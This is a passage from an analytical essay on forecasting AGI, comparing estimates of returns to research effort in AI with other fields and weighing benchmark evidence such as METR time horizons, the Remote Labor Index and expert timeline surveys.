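The table compares estimates of m for AI with the values implied by Bloom and colleagues' β figures (m = 1/β). Three of the AI estimates come from a comparison in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026). Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made the estimates for language models and image recognition, and Ege Erdil and colleagues made the one for chess programs.

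| Field | m | Range given |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 5 | – |
| AI: language models | 1.9 | 1.1–3.2 |
| AI: image recognition | 1.3 | 0.7–2.1 |
| AI: cost of running models (Tadepalli) | 1.1 | 0.5–2.5 |
| AI: cost of training models (Cunningham and colleagues) | 1.0 | – |
| US companies | 0.9 | – |
| AI: chess programs | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 |
| Cotton | 0.4 | – |
| US economy | 0.3 | – |
| Wheat, soybeans and corn | 0.14–0.16 | – |

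All the AI estimates imply a φ below 1, so on this evidence AI research fits step 2. Its research productivity has fallen much faster than in the older fields. If effort triples every year while efficiency keeps growing at the same rate, a unit of effort yields a third of the percentage growth it did a year earlier. Research productivity in chips took about 16 years to fall that much. AI still gets more from each doubling of effort than farming does, because its efficiency rises so quickly.

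The comparison is loose because the two groups of economists counted effort differently. Bloom and colleagues divided research spending by wages. AI companies spend much of their research money on computing power, which gets cheaper while wages rise. Suppose a company spends its whole budget on computation, doubles that budget in a year when wages don't change, and gets 1.5 times as much computation per dollar. Its effort has doubled if we divide spending by wages, but tripled if we count the computation it can buy. If efficiency also tripled, m is 1.6 by the first method and 1.0 by the second.

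The unit of progress matters even more. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Cunningham and colleagues treat capability as the exponential of that score, and on their figures it doubles 6.5 times for each doubling of efficiency. Measured this way, the same research has an m of 6.5, higher than for chips. They note that this number depends on the scale chosen for the index.

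In Davidson's forecasts, m doesn't affect the chance of AGI per doubling, but the growth rate of effort strongly affects the chance per year. Suppose each doubling has a 3.5% chance of producing AGI, roughly what Davidson's settings gave for 2020. If effort grows 11% a year, as he assumed, the chance of AGI is about 0.5% a year. If effort triples every year, the chance is about 5.5% a year. The second figure is probably too high, since a few companies aren't the whole field and their recent hiring adds to decades of earlier work. But someone who accepts the per-doubling rule still has to decide whose effort counts, and that decision can change the yearly chance tenfold.

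### Cheaper work and new work

Davidson's definition of AGI limits cost, so reaching AGI depends partly on efficiency. If running costs fell threefold a year, a program that did a lawyer's work for a hundred times the lawyer's fee would meet the limit in a little over four years. Falling costs would not help with legal cases that no program can handle at any price.

Tadepalli builds this difference into a model of AI research. He defines efficiency as how much research a unit of computation produces on tasks that AI can already do, and capability as the share of research tasks that AI can do. Earlier models mostly represented research as one quantity, so enough weak researchers could replace any strong one. He objects that this would mean enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

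He estimates efficiency much as Cunningham and colleagues do, but focuses on the cost of running models rather than training them. Efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, which gives a return of 1.07.

Capability is harder to estimate because nobody has published a full list of research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Tadepalli uses tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures how long skilled people take to complete software and research tasks. An AI system's time horizon is the length of the tasks, in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. Since 2023, the longest time horizon has doubled every 131 days. Tadepalli calculates from the spread of task lengths in METR's tests that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. He attributes 46% of the growth in time horizons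 to better software and the rest to more computation.

Together, these imply that each doubling of research effort shrinks the human-only share of research tasks by a factor of about 2.5. Tadepalli also expresses this as a return of 3.45, with a range from 0.6 to 8.2. This return measures how fast the upper limit on research output rises as fewer tasks are left for people, so it isn't comparable with the m of 5 for chips.

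The same research can therefore have different returns on the two measures, so an estimate of one can't be used as an estimate of the other. A forecaster who knew only that efficiency doubles with each doubling of effort couldn't work out how many new tasks AI systems would be able to do as a result.

One reply is that if training becomes three times as efficient, a company can train the same model for a third of the price or a better model for the same price. Cunningham and colleagues rely on this when they link efficiency to the Epoch index, where tripling efficiency adds about seven points. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. But the link is fitted to existing models and tests, so it may not hold for abilities those tests leave out. Cunningham and colleagues also think AI could improve quickly at the narrow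 skills needed to optimize algorithms without improving as fast at other work.

Another weakness is that some gains in efficiency may depend on scale. Researchers who retrained older kinds of model found that much of the improvement between 2012 and 2023 came from changes that help large models far more than small ones. Gains that didn't depend on scale were only about 9% a year. Dividing this by Tadepalli's figure for research staff gives a return of about 0.1, lower than for corn. He includes this estimate in his average but notes that it is far from the others.

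### Is AI research already slowing?

In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues think AI research probably gets harder as the field matures, as Bloom and colleagues found in other fields. They say it is unclear whether this is already slowing AI research or whether automation will first make research much more productive.

Genewein and colleagues base their argument for the second possibility on the 18-fold rise in the number of researchers working to sustain Moore's law. Training that many people took decades. A company with AI systems as good as human researchers could run 20 times as many within hours by moving computers from other jobs. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips, more investment and better algorithms together multiply the effective supply of computation about tenfold a year. At that rate, an 18-fold increase in artificial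 researchers would take little more than a year. They conclude that harder research may be only a minor obstacle, but they limit this argument to the thinking part of research, because artificial researchers would still have to run experiments and wait for the results.

Progress has sped up on METR's measure. The time horizon doubled every 196 days over 2019–2025 as a whole, but every 131 days from 2023, which is about 50% faster. Meanwhile, leading companies were more than doubling their staff every year. So AI could be advancing faster while each researcher contributes less to its growth rate, just as chip density kept doubling while research productivity fell.

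Whether AI's contribution to research can outweigh the growing difficulty depends on how much a better model speeds up the work. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that progress would accelerate, even with no growth in staff or computing power, if each extra point on the Epoch index made research at least 15% more productive. A survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain from using Claude implies about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues consider that an overestimate, but they think the figure has been rising. In Tadepalli's simulations, which vary the inputs across published estimates, 49% of runs end in self-sustaining acceleration, though he warns against reading this as a probability.

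Automation also makes research effort hard to count. If each copy of an AI system counts as a researcher, a company could double cumulative research effort several times in a year just by running more copies. The per-doubling rule would give each doubling the same chance of producing AGI, even if the copies were too weak to make the missing discoveries. This is essentially Tadepalli's objection about first-year students. If copies don't count, the rule leaves out what may become the main source of research.

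### Can anyone measure the distance to AGI?

Davidson says his framework can apply to a case without being useful there. Someone could use it to forecast when the next iPhone will come out, but that would be pointless if Apple had already announced the date. He also considers it less useful when people can measure their progress towards a goal. In 2021 he set such measurements aside for AGI, but there are now many more of them.

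The Remote Labor Index tests AI systems on 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis. Half of the projects took a professional more than 11.5 hours. Human judges compare each result with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best system succeeded on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. By July 2026 the record was 16.1%, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). On 9 November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 41.3%.

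Over those 13 months, the success rate rose more than 16-fold. Davidson's isolated forecaster would have learned only that AGI had not arrived, and would have slightly lowered their estimate of the chance of reaching it.

Even so, we can't tell from the record when the success rate will reach a particular level, because curves that pass through the same two scores can give different dates. If the success rate keeps rising by the same number of percentage points each month, it reaches 95% in about 18 months. If the odds of success keep growing by the same factor each month, as they do along an S-shaped curve, it takes about 13 months. If the failure rate keeps shrinking by the same proportion each month, it takes more than five years.

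Part of the rise in scores since October 2025 came from spending more and organizing the work better, not from the models themselves. 新智元 reports that the July systems had a second AI agent criticize the work and send it back for correction, and that the leading model had a budget of up to $150 per project while others had $50. These changes might not matter for forecasting AGI, since Davidson's definition allows any collection of programs within the cost limit, but they make the trend harder to extrapolate.

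Epoch AI's tests of the same models were less encouraging. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks that Epoch's staff do. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, although Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% on the detailed grading and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for first attempts and miss the most important findings.

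These results are compatible with the 41.3%, because the two sets of tasks are different and a client buying one finished product may accept work that an employer would send back. A model can also average 82% and still fail every task, since a report that meets four-fifths of its requirements can be unusable. The average doesn't show how hard the last fifth will be.

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, suggest several reasons why models do better on ordinary benchmarks than on real work. Test designers often aim to separate new models from old ones rather than compare them with people, they prefer tasks that are easy to grade, and companies sometimes train models for particular tests. The Remote Labor Index and Epoch's tests reduce these problems by using real work and human graders, but they cover only a small part of what people do.

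If someone could measure the share of cognitive tasks that AI can't yet do, we could use Tadepalli's figures to estimate roughly how many doublings of research effort it would take to reach a known threshold. Suppose again that AI can't do 40% of tasks, and that his figures for research tasks also hold for other cognitive tasks. Getting AI to do 95% of tasks would then take about 2.2 doublings, and getting to 99% would take about 3.9. With other plausible values for the spread of task lengths, reaching 95% could take anywhere from 1.6 to 5.6 doublings.

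The 40% is invented, and the rest of the calculation assumes that longer tasks are harder for AI systems. 新智元 reports that this is true in fields such as programming but not on the Remote Labor Index. METR's tasks come from software and research, so Tadepalli's estimate may be reasonable for AI research and badly wrong for architecture or animation. Even for AI research, the best list of tasks is private. Anthropic has divided its own model development into 378 categories and rated how far AI has automated each one, but has published only the totals.

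People can now measure progress towards particular thresholds, such as a score of 95% on the Remote Labor Index, but nobody has shown which threshold corresponds to AGI. That leaves some uncertainty for a prior to describe, though much less than a forecaster would have if they knew only that AGI hasn't arrived. For the next few years, the direct evidence deserves far more weight than Davidson's 8%.

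### How far current forecasts differ

Direct evidence has not led forecasters to agree. In November 2026, Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind and co-authored *From AGI to ASI*, gave a provisional 65% chance that "Minimal AGI" will arrive before 2028, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reported median dates of 2050 from experts and 2047 from superforecasters for a different milestone, assuming it comes this century.

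Part of the gap comes from different definitions. Legg uses "Minimal AGI" for an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive task people typically can. The panel's milestone requires AI to beat professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, so falling short in just one would delay it. The panel also answered in April and May, before most of the year's AI proofs and before the Remote Labor Index passed 5%. These differences seem unlikely to account for more than twenty years, but we can't tell how much they explain without forecasts of both milestones from the same people.

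We can convert both forecasts into a chance of AGI per doubling of research effort, but the result depends on how we count effort. If effort triples every year, Legg's forecast gives a chance of about 45% per doubling, and the experts' forecast gives about 2%. If effort grows by 11% a year, the same expert forecast gives about 17% per doubling.
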